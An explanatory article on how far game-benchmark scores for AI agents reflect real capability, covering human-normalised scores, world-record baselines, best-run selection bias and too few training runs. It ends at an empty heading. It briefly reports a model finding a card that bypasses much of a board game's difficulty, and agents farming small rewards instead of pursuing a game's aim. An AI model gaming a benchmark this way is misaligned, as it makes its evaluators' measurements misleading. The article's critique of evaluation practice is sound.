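# Do benchmark scores for game-playing AI agents reflect real capability?

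## What does a game benchmark score measure?

A game benchmark is a set of games, with rules for playing and scoring them, on which researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) programs called agents. Games suit this purpose well because they take little computing power to run, a program can play them thousands of times, and most already keep score. Some agents start with no knowledge of a game and learn it by playing repeatedly. Others are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which have already trained on large amounts of text and have to work out the game as they play.

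A published score reduces all of this play to one number. Readers tend to treat that number as a sign of the agent's capability, but whether they should depends partly on how it was produced.

### Playing, learning and scoring

Agents that learn a game from scratch use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each turn the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, which in Atari games is the change in the player's points. This repeats until the episode ends, usually when the player loses the last life. The agent's score for the episode is the sum of its rewards. A reward may arrive thousands of turns after the action that earned it, so the agent has to learn which of its many actions led to the reward.

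During training, the agent plays many episodes and learns to choose more rewarding actions more often. To evaluate it, researchers typically turn learning off, let the agent play more episodes and publish its average score.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for this kind of test. It introduced software, called ALE, that connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. ALE sends the agent's joystick moves to the game and returns the screen and the points. Hundreds of games are available, and researchers commonly use about 60 of them or a subset of those. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using these games: they are varied, people find them interesting and hard, and an independent party made them. Independence matters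 because researchers who design their own test may unintentionally design it to suit their own method. The 2013 paper also called for a single method that could handle all the games. Bellemare and colleagues chose their method's settings on a few training games before testing it on the others.

The best-known result on ALE comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict how much future reward each action will bring. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games, with the same algorithm and settings throughout. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the result is about a general way of learning, and no single trained agent could play all 49 games.

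DQN's score also counts the total points it earned, although the agent learned to score often rather than to earn the most points. Point values vary so much between games that it is hard to use the same settings for all of them, so Mnih and colleagues capped every reward during training at plus or minus one. An agent trained this way has no reason to prefer a target worth 1,000 points to one worth 1 point.

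### Frames, steps and runs

A frame is one screen image, and Atari games produce 60 of them a second. Agents seldom make a fresh choice for each one. The frameskip is the number of frames for which each chosen action repeats before the agent decides again, and one such decision is an agent step. DQN used a frameskip of 4 and so made 15 decisions per second of play. (Changing the frameskip can change the score considerably, even when the learning method stays the same.)

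The frame budget is the total number of frames an agent may experience in training. For DQN it was 200 million per game, or 50 million agent steps, which is about 38 days of continuous play. Daley and Amato (2021) calculated in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* that all 49 games together come to about 5.2 years. The units are easy to confuse. For DQN, Mnih and colleagues counted only the frames on which the agent made a choice, so they wrote "50 million frames" where later papers write 200 million.

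A run is one complete training of an agent or, for a language model, one complete attempt at the benchmark. Chance affects each run, for example through the network's starting values and the random moves an agent makes to explore. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and changing it gives a fresh run of the same method. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that two runs with the same seed can still differ, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable.

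A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent at one moment in its training. Agents can get worse as they train, so the score depends on which checkpoint researchers evaluate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested their agent after every million steps and kept the best version.

### Putting different games on one scale

A good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Video Pinball is in the tens of thousands, so raw points from different games cannot go into one average. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a chosen human's score at 100%:

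human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Space Invaders, random play scored 148 points, the human tester 1,652 and DQN 1,976. DQN's margin over random play was 1,828 points and the human's was 1,504, so DQN's normalised score is about 122%. A normalised score can also be negative. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' variant of DQN, did very slightly worse than random play in Gravitar.

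A human-normalized score depends on how well the human played, and researchers rarely measure that again. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, takes its random-play and human scores from a fixed table.

With every game on the same scale, researchers can combine dozens of results into one figure, but that figure can differ greatly depending on which average they use. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241%, well above the human level of 100%, while its median was 93.5%, slightly below it.

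Most of the gap comes from a few games. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 points. The human tester beat that by only about 1,041 points, while DQN beat it by 26,427. Dividing DQN's margin by the human's gives a normalised score of roughly 2,540%. Without Video Pinball, DQN's mean over the other 48 games would be 193%. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout together make up nearly half of the total used to calculate DQN's mean.

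The median has the opposite fault. It is the score of the middle game when all 49 are ranked by score, which for DQN is Fishing Derby. The median would still be 93.5% if DQN had scored 0% on all 24 games below Fishing Derby or doubled its scores on the 24 games above it.

The two averages can even rank methods differently. Double DQN had a mean of 330% and a median of 115%. Gorila, a version of DQN spread over many machines, had a mean of 495% and a median of 96%. By the mean Gorila is clearly ahead, and by the median it is behind. (Van Hasselt and colleagues caution that the two systems differ too much for a clean comparison.)

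Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. It pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adopts it because a few unusually high runs would otherwise overstate an agent's typical performance. I think it is a better summary than either of the older ones, but it still drops the games on which an agent fails worst, and those may be the interesting ones.

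### What changes with a language model

A language model usually isn't trained on the game, so there is no frame budget to report, although its training text may well include descriptions of a famous game. The model needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and passes its moves to the game. Every move also adds to the computation used, because the model generates text to decide what to do.

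A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the harness had the largest effect of any part of the test set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, switching the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Those figures come from programming, but the same issue arises in games, notably the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI advises that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out the most a model can do calls for the best harness available.

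Language models' scores also vary from run to run. Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, with several prompts and settings and got averages between 74% and 80%. Repeating the test with nothing changed produced a spread about as wide. Evaluators usually run that benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results, but in a separate comparison of companies that host models, Epoch AI did only four runs to save money. A long game costs far more per attempt than a short quiz, so evaluators are more tempted to run it only a few times.

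### Three claims from one number

People use game scores to support at least three claims: that an agent reached this score under these conditions, that one method is better than another, and that an agent has some general ability, such as planning or learning. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the same principle, that test results support particular claims and stronger claims need more evidence.

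One run is enough to show that an agent reached a score, provided the researchers also report the conditions. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call this a demonstration. In their example, an agent learns a simple maze and, by the end of training, reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, close to the best possible. This shows that such an agent can learn the maze, but not that another would, and Patterson and colleagues ask whether they got lucky. When they trained 30 agents with the same algorithm, the best performed far better than the worst.

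They compare an agent to a laboratory rat and a learning method to the rat's subspecies. A biologist who watches one rat run a maze learns about that rat, but needs to watch many rats to learn about the subspecies. Similarly, to claim that one method is better than another, researchers need to run both repeatedly under the same conditions and estimate how much luck could have contributed to the result. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained a popular method called PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed, so a researcher who had tried PPO only once on that task might have concluded that it does not work.

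The choice of games also affects the result. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN with Rainbow, a later method, on several subsets of the Atari games. Which method scored higher depended on the subset. Repeating the runs cannot remove this dependence, because every repetition uses the same games.

A claim about general ability also raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability people say it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model testing, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of that ability. Often nobody has clearly defined the ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were testing or gave none.

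DQN's average score over 49 games combines very different results on games that seem to involve planning. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks at once. In Montezuma's Revenge, which calls for much longer plans, DQN scored no points. Mnih and colleagues described games that need longer-term planning as a major challenge for every existing agent. To show that an agent plans, a researcher would have to pick games that cannot be won without planning, and then rule out other ways of getting the points, such as memorising a sequence of moves that happens to work.

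Castro argues that most researchers in the field want methods that will also work on practical problems, rather than a superhuman player of old video games. A higher score is useful to them if they also understand why the method works and where else it would work.

Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that a high score does not by itself show progress in AI. In some games, they explained, an agent can get the most points by endlessly repeating a series of small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the aim of the game. They still used the score because most other researchers reported it.

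## How good is the human an agent is compared with?

Nearly every human-normalised Atari score is measured against the same person's play. For the 2015 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues had a professional games tester practise each of 49 games for about two hours and then play it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and could not pause the game or reload a saved position. The tester's average score in each game became the 100% mark.

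That suited the paper's claim that DQN played at a level comparable to the tester's. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the result, makes the same modest comparison with a professional games tester. But when the human score is set at 100%, readers can easily take any higher score to mean better than human. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, cites Agent57, whose developers at DeepMind claimed superhuman performance when it passed the human score in all 57 games then in standard use.

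Researchers disagree about how to describe the human tester. Mnih and colleagues called the tester a professional. Fan calls the scores the human average, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) puts them in a column headed "Gamer", and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls them a beginner's. The tester tested games for a living but had played each one for only two hours, so "professional" and "beginner" are both partly accurate.

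The human scores also vary between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists a human score of 2,666 in Krull, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 2,109. Both list 1,598 for random play, so the human's margin over random play is less than half as large in the second paper. Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements, scored 8,742 in Krull. Its margin over random play is 669% of the human's using the first paper's scores and about 1,400% using the second's.

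### Measuring against world records

Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 of their 61 Atari games on Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video-game high scores. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow.

Video Pinball inflates this mean even more than it inflated DQN's. That one game accounts for about 85% of the mean, and without it the records average about 15,000%. The median record is still more than 20 times as far above random play as Rainbow's typical score.

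They then proposed a scale with the record at 100%:

records-based score = 100% × (agent − random) / (record − random)

On this scale, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.20% and a mean of 24.10%, and they exceed the human record in two games. In half the games, Rainbow covered about 4% or less of the distance between random play and the human record.

Take Space Invaders, where random play scores 148, Rainbow 18,789 and the tester 1,669 in the table most later papers use (the 2015 paper has 1,652). Rainbow's margin over random play is 18,641 points and the tester's is about 1,521, which gives 1,226% on the usual scale. The world record is 621,535, a margin of 621,387, so on the records-based scale the same play earns 3.0%. The gap between the two scales varies a good deal from game to game:

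| Game | Tester | World record | Rainbow | Usual scale | Records-based scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 12.1 | 100 | 99.6 | 829% | 99.6% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 417.5 | 1,444% | 48% |
| Space Invaders | 1,669 | 621,535 | 18,789 | 1,226% | 3.0% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 4,234 | 6% | 4% |

Rainbow is close to the human record in Boxing, however it is measured, but far below both the tester and the record holder in Private Eye. The tester got 68% of the way from random play to the record in Private Eye, but only about 0.002% of the way in Video Pinball. Matching the tester, which counts as 100% on the usual scale, therefore takes very different levels of skill in different games, and averaging over the games hides this.

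How good the human is also helps explain which games took agents longest. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent that passed the usual human score in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, where Agent57 had needed 78 billion. Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last games in which either agent passed that score. Agents find these games hard because they have to explore for a long time before they score any points.

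### Have agents broken the records since?

Fan's 2021 review extended the list of human records to all 57 games and added a count of how many an agent had reached. At least 35 of the records had not been reached by the best agents of the time.

The same review shows why the count is useful. Agent57's mean on the records-based scale was 126%, even though it did not beat the record in most games, because a few enormous scores pulled the average up. Fan therefore also reports a mean that caps each game's score at 200%.

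*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) makes the largest claim so far. Its agent, LBC, trains three networks together and learns how to blend their choices as it plays. The team reports that LBC surpassed 24 human world records within one billion frames, or about 193 days of continuous play. They averaged scores over five seeds and took a moving average over 32 episodes, rather than picking the best run. They note that Agent57's developers had published the highest scores reached during training. By that more generous rule, LBC's median on the usual scale would have been 1,934%.

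Some of these broken records may be ties. Under Fan's definition, an agent that equals a record counts as having broken it. GDI-H³, an earlier agent that Fan helped to develop, exactly matched the listed records in Boxing (100), Pong (21), Breakout (864) and Chopper Command (999,999). Nobody can score more than 21 in Pong, so an agent can't beat the human record there. If LBC's count of 24 follows the same definition, it probably includes several ties like these.

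*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviewed the question again and concluded that no agent had averaged more than 80% of the best human scores. It put LBC first, at 76.67%, while listing it at 11,236% on the usual scale. The conclusion depends on the 200% cap, since Agent57's uncapped mean was already above 100%. Even with the cap, LBC's results could still vary widely between games. If it reached 100% or more in 24 of the 57 games, it averaged at most about 60% in the other 33.

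### The case against using records

World records are also an odd reference. Specialists set them, often in single games that last several hours, longer than most agent tests allow. A record is one person's best game out of an unknown number of attempts, while an agent's published score is usually an average, so an agent could sometimes beat the record and still average well below it.

Twin Galaxies lists some records as a playing time or a distance instead of a score, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the points for games including Enduro, a driving game. The site's players also had no reason to use the game settings that researchers choose for agents.

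More seriously, the standard software can make a record unreachable. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender the emulator deducts a million points when the score reaches a million. Their first version of Rainbow played Asterix almost perfectly but still finished with what looked like a random score between zero and one million. The records in Video Pinball and Defender are 89 million and 6 million, so an agent cannot approach them unless researchers correct for the deduction. GDI-H³ scored 978,190 in Video Pinball and 970,540 in Defender, which suggests that it had run into this limit. On the records-based scale, those scores are only about 1% and 16%.

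The records-based scale can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, and some records may still stand more because of the emulator than because of the agents' limits. This doesn't justify the older claim, because calling an agent superhuman compares it with what people can do, and a tester with two hours' practice is poor evidence of that. In Space Invaders the best human score is more than 370 times the tester's, and differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Records are the better check on claims of superhuman play, provided that researchers exclude or repair the games where the comparison is invalid. The tester is more useful for checking the claim that an agent plays about as well as a newcomer. Publishing both comparisons takes little effort, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* does so in adjacent columns.

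### Reaction times and direct access to the game

Even a well-chosen human may play under different conditions from the machine. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest can be unequal. The two sides may differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take and how fast they can take them, experience, stored knowledge such as chess openings, computing power, exposure to fear and fatigue, and common sense. In contests between people, organisers usually regulate the first two, for example with weight classes, and treat most of the rest as part of a player's skill.

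Most of the argument over DeepMind's AlphaStar, an agent that plays the war game StarCraft II, was about what it could see and how it controlled its many units. AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. In those matches it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from every player, while a human has to move a camera around to see the same things. DeepMind then changed the agent so that it also had to move the camera, and MaNa won the live match that followed. One match is too little evidence to show how much the camera mattered, especially as DeepMind had altered the agent in between. Critics also objected that AlphaStar controlled its units more efficiently than any human could.

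OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, received a list of facts about the game, including the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a human has to click on the units one at a time. It could also choose an action and its target directly, without aiming a mouse. OpenAI set its reaction time at 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a human's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed the agents interrupting spells and coordinating attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Matching the reaction times did not remove the agents' advantage, because human players still had to find the information on a screen before they could react to it.

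OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, in a match with a restricted choice of characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. An agent's win rate against the public can be high even if a few people have learned to exploit a weakness in its play.

Atari agents that play from the screen have less of an advantage of this kind. DQN saw the same picture as the tester, although it could make 15 decisions a second without tiring. It also had far more practice, with 38 days of play per game to the tester's two hours. But the tester already knew what ladders and skulls are. In River Raid, an agent gets points immediately for shooting a fuel tank but can play for longer if it collects the fuel. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents did not learn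 to value the fuel and so died quickly, whereas a person can guess what fuel is for.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine more or less equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They seem right to argue that a win doesn't prove human-level intelligence, but narrower claims don't need complete fairness. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied on a person to place its stones, but a robot arm would not have made it a better player. In StarCraft II, however, handling the controls quickly is part of human skill at the game, so a machine that skips that work may win without better strategy. Canaan and colleagues add that fast reactions and wide access to data may be exactly what people want from a machine in practical work. Researchers have to say which advantages the agent had and claim no more than the match can support.

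### A human trial with experience on record

Language-model benchmarks that use a human reference, including ARC-AGI-3, also have to choose which humans to compare with. One of the more careful attempts is Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which tested whether models improve when they repeatedly play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game. At the launch in July, the only human reference was one experienced player who recalled completing 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI guessed that newcomers would complete between zero and eight on their first attempt. The models were far below the experienced player, but nobody had measured how they compared with anyone else.

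*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the proper trial that Epoch AI then ran. Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch AI paid 15 people $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. Their experience with this game, and with games in general, varied. Each person had ten playthroughs, and the better of the last two counted. The models followed the same rule. People who wanted to stop early could name their next two playthroughs as the scored ones. The human players used a text-based website built on the models' version of the game, with a few visual aids, and had almost exactly the same information as the models.

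The best participant completed all 21 objectives. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI found that the best models now averaged above the median participant and occasionally matched the top one. This is more informative than a percentage of one expert's score because it compares the models with a range of people who had a similar chance to learn.

The human group is still small and drawn from the personal and professional contacts of the benchmark's creators. Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out early, which would raise the human average if they left because they were doing badly. GPT-6 Astra had also found a card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, and the top human had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card for the models in September, but the human scores date from before the ban, so the comparison with the top human is now somewhat less fair to the models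 than it looks.

Epoch AI has also removed the detailed human results from the benchmark page and refers readers to a social-media thread for them. The chart has one line for the average participant and one for the best, but it does not show how much experience either line represents.

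## How much do best-score reporting and too few runs distort a result?

Best-score reporting means publishing the highest result among several runs, checkpoints or settings as if it were typical. Some published agent scores are the best of many attempts, and comparing them with another agent's average is unfair to the other agent. Even when nobody selects the best score, chance can distort a result because researchers usually train an agent only a few times on each game.

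### Where a best score can come from

Researchers have at least four chances to pick a favourable result:

- They can test the agent many times during training and report the checkpoint that scored highest.
- They can train it with several seeds and report the best run.
- They can try several hyperparameters (settings that researchers fix before training, such as how fast the agent learns) and report the setting that worked best.
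- They can make any of these choices separately for each game, or report whichever version of their method did best on each one.

The reported result for CURL, an Atari agent from 2020, came from the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints tested during training. For SUNRISE, a later agent, the reported results came from the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, with three runs per setting.

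Agarwal and colleagues measured how much these choices had helped by giving the same advantage to DER, an older agent that both teams had used for comparison. When they picked DER's best test, as CURL's developers had done for CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result. CURL had looked better than DER only because its developers had used a more generous rule. For SUNRISE, Agarwal's team gave DER a dummy hyperparameter, which had no effect on the agent, and picked the best of eight "settings" for each game. Because the agents were identical, this could only select for luck, and it accounted for much of SUNRISE's reported lead.

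### How large the bias is

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a method's score varies from run to run around a mean of μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The best of n runs falls below some value only if all n runs do. If one run has a probability p of falling below that value, the best of n independent runs has a probability of pⁿ, which is smaller. Working out the average of the best score from these probabilities gives:

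expected best of n runs = μ + c(n) × σ

Here c(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

In this integral, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. For three runs it comes to exactly 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. For a method with a mean score of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the formula gives:

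| Runs | c(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1,169 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1,233 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,308 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,450 |

If one team reports its best of ten runs and another reports the average for the same method, the first team will appear to have improved the method by about 31%. More runs make an average more reliable, but they inflate a best score further. Each of the first few runs adds more bias than later runs do, so the best of three already has more than a third of the bias of the best of 50.

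*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) provides a good check on the formula, although it concerns ordinary prediction programs and not games. It measured how much a random forest, a common method that uses some randomness, appeared to gain when researchers reported only the score from its best seed. The average gain over 1,965 datasets was 0.012 for the best of 5 seeds, 0.016 for the best of 10 and 0.026 for the best of 100, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Dividing each gain by c(n) gives a standard deviation of about 0.0104 every time, so the formula fits very well. Logistic regression, whose training has no randomness, gained nothing from 100 seeds.

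Game scores often don't follow a normal distribution. When Tanaka and Mahmood checked their 100-run experiments, only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with one. Some were lopsided, and others had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that failed. For such scores, c(n) is only a rough guide. For instance, if an agent finds a trick worth 10,000 points in one run out of ten, the best of three runs usually won't include it, but the best of 50 almost certainly will.

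The bias matters most when methods score similarly. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses what happens when researchers choose among several models as test results accumulate. The bias builds up while the models are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. So picking the best of five runs will not put a much weaker method ahead, but it could easily decide between two methods a few per cent apart, and many published improvements are of that size.

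### Three runs of Atlantis

*MHWA* (2026) reports every run separately, which makes it possible to see what picking would have done. The paper introduces an agent that learns 14 Atari games from recordings of another agent's play, with one network for all the games. Its developers trained it three times and also trained an earlier agent, JOWA-70M, three times for comparison. Their scores in Atlantis, a shooting game, were:

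| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHWA | 3,320,456 | 1,078,588 | 673,156 | 1,690,733 |
| JOWA-70M | 3,167,275 | 125,788 | 2,885,638 | 2,059,567 |

MHWA's best run scored almost twice its mean and nearly five times its worst run. Its developers published the mean, so they did not benefit from this spread. MHWA is behind in Atlantis by the mean, but would have been ahead if both teams had published their best runs. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the two means differ by about 369,000 points, while the standard error of that difference, roughly how far chance alone tends to move it, is about 1.3 million.

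Luck partly cancels out when researchers pick one run and report it for every game, because a run that did well in Atlantis may have done badly elsewhere. MHWA's three runs had interquartile mean human-normalised scores of 83.7%, 92.2% and 84.4% over the 14 games, an average of 86.7%. Reporting only the best run would have raised the result by 5.5 points. Picking the best run separately for each game would have raised it to about 115%, moving the agent from below the human tester's level to above it. The interquartile mean does not prevent this, because it discards a few extreme scores, while picking the best run for each game raises nearly every score.

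Developers can do the same with a language model by having it play each game twice and keeping the higher score. Under the formula, that adds about 0.56 standard deviations to each game's score.

### Picking a checkpoint

The most common form of best-score reporting on Atari takes place within a single run. Researchers pause training at regular intervals to test the agent. *Chainer RL* (Fujita, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2019), which documents a software library that reproduces well-known agents, describes two rules for choosing the published score. Under "best-eval", the published score is the highest average from any of these tests. Under "re-eval", researchers retest the checkpoint that produced the highest average and publish the new result.

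In the reproduced set-ups, an agent is tested every 250,000 steps over 50 million agent steps of training, or 200 times. If these were independent tests of equally good agents, the best score would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. The actual bias is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and early ones are usually too weak to produce the best score. Still, testing every 125,000 steps would double the number of checkpoints to 400 and tend to raise the best-eval score without any change to the agent. Shorter tests also raise it, because their results vary more.

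Each test lasts 125,000 steps, so 200 tests add 25 million steps to the 50 million of training. The agent learns nothing from these extra steps, but the researchers use them to choose which agent to report, and the usual frame budget doesn't count them.

Readers often compare scores from papers that follow different evaluation rules. According to Fujita and colleagues, the published results for DQN and Rainbow used re-eval, while those for IQN, a later relative of DQN, used best-eval. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) reported that A3C beat the best earlier Atari results after half the training time. Fujita and colleagues could not make a fair comparison with those results because the scores relied on demonstrations that are not public. They instead used another team's A3C results, which followed best-eval.

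Re-evaluating the best checkpoint removes the luck of one favourable test, but it doesn't show what happened to the agent afterwards. Machado and colleagues compared two agents in Centipede, a shooting game. An agent using Sarsa(λ), an older learning method, with hand-designed features reached a high score early in training and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance declined less. A table of best checkpoints would put the Sarsa(λ) agent well ahead without showing that it had lost most of what it learned.

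Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent that collapses would then get a low score. But this rule also penalises an agent for trying risky moves while it is still learning, even if it would play well once it stopped. Whether a collapse matters depends on what the agent is for. Someone who only wants a working Centipede player can save the best checkpoint and ignore the collapse, but this doesn't work for an agent meant to keep learning on its own, since nobody may be there to test it and stop it at the right moment.

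### Testing the winners again

A fresh test is the most direct way to find out how much luck contributed to a selected result. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, had reason to run one because their system picks a winner from about 230 programs for each task. A language model produces these programs by rewriting parts of a learning algorithm. Every program gets a short training run with one seed, and the more promising ones get a longer run with two. The best five get full training with three seeds each, and the one with the highest average wins.

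Li and colleagues retested nine winners on control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. Seven scored lower than when the system selected them, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where a top score is about 1. The other two scored higher. The paper reports the retest scores instead of the selection scores.

Seven out of nine is weak evidence by itself. If winners' scores were equally likely to go up or down, at least seven would go down about 9% of the time. But a fall is expected in theory, and it should be modest because the last stage compares only five programs and averages each over three runs. If all five were equally good, the winner's score would on average be too high by about 0.67 of the standard deviation of a single run, compared with 1.16 for the best of five single runs. The retest may also understate the bias a little, because the paper lists the same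 three seeds for all its full training runs, so the new runs may have shared some of the luck of the old ones.

Too few runs can also make a very large improvement look small, as happened with MountainCar, one of the nine tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a run either solves the task, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. In an early test of the winning program with three seeds, two runs failed by chance, and the average was −178.6. With ten seeds, the program succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9, while the original algorithm failed all ten times.

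### When nobody picks

A small number of runs can mislead even if researchers report all of them. Peter Henderson and colleagues drew attention to this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts that they trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

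Suppose two teams each train the same method five times and average the results. If the method's scores have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 200 × √(2/5), or about 126 points. In about a third of such comparisons, the averages will differ by more than 12% even though the method is the same. Reducing the standard error to 50 points would take 32 runs per team. Even then, a real improvement of 10% would pass the usual test of statistical significance only about half the time.

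Chance findings also become more likely as a project tests more changes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who choose which seeds to report can make many comparisons without realising it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. There is then a 64% chance that at least one will look like an improvement. If the researcher publishes only that one, the result can mislead readers even if the paper accurately reports the average of all its runs.

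Many of the best-known Atari results come from a single run per game. Fujita and colleagues list one run for the published scores of DQN, IQN and Rainbow. When they trained Rainbow three times on Chopper Command, it averaged 103,942 points with a standard deviation of about 170,000, so one run must have scored far more than the other two. The published score was 16,654. Their program may differ slightly from the original, but with a spread that wide, no single run could show how well Rainbow typically plays this game.

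### The Atari 100k study

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much this affects published comparisons. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark researchers use to study how quickly agents learn. It has 26 games, and an agent may take only 100,000 steps in each, or about two hours of play. Most papers on it had reported three or five runs.

The team trained five agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of 26 games. To imitate smaller studies, they drew a few of the 100 runs at random and calculated the median score over the 26 games, and they repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians showed how much a published median could have varied if the same researchers had run their experiment again.

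With too few runs, a published median score could have varied a great deal. Some published medians were well above what the agent typically achieved, and others were well below. DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. On this benchmark, a reliable median needed between 50 and 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

The team also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, the two medians could differ by 20%, even with 100 runs each.

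Averaging the medians from many small studies would not remove all of the error, because a median from only a few runs is also biased. SPR's five-run median differed from its 100-run median by 3 percentage points on average, while its estimated lead over a version of DrQ was only 8 points.

Other benchmarks had similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a new method would beat an older one on a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. For several claimed improvements, the probability was only 50–70%, and for one it was 40–50%, where 50% means no difference. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have beaten.

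The gap between DQN's early results and those of the best recent agents is far too wide for random seeds to explain, so these findings do not rule out progress in the field. The doubtful claims are the gains of a few per cent that each paper reports over the last, and researchers use those gains to decide which ideas to build on.

Researchers do so few runs mainly because of the computing time required. The study's 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days on a single graphics processor, even though the benchmark was designed to need little computing. Five runs on each of 50 or more games with the standard 200 million frames would take over 1,000 days.

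### Getting more from a handful of runs

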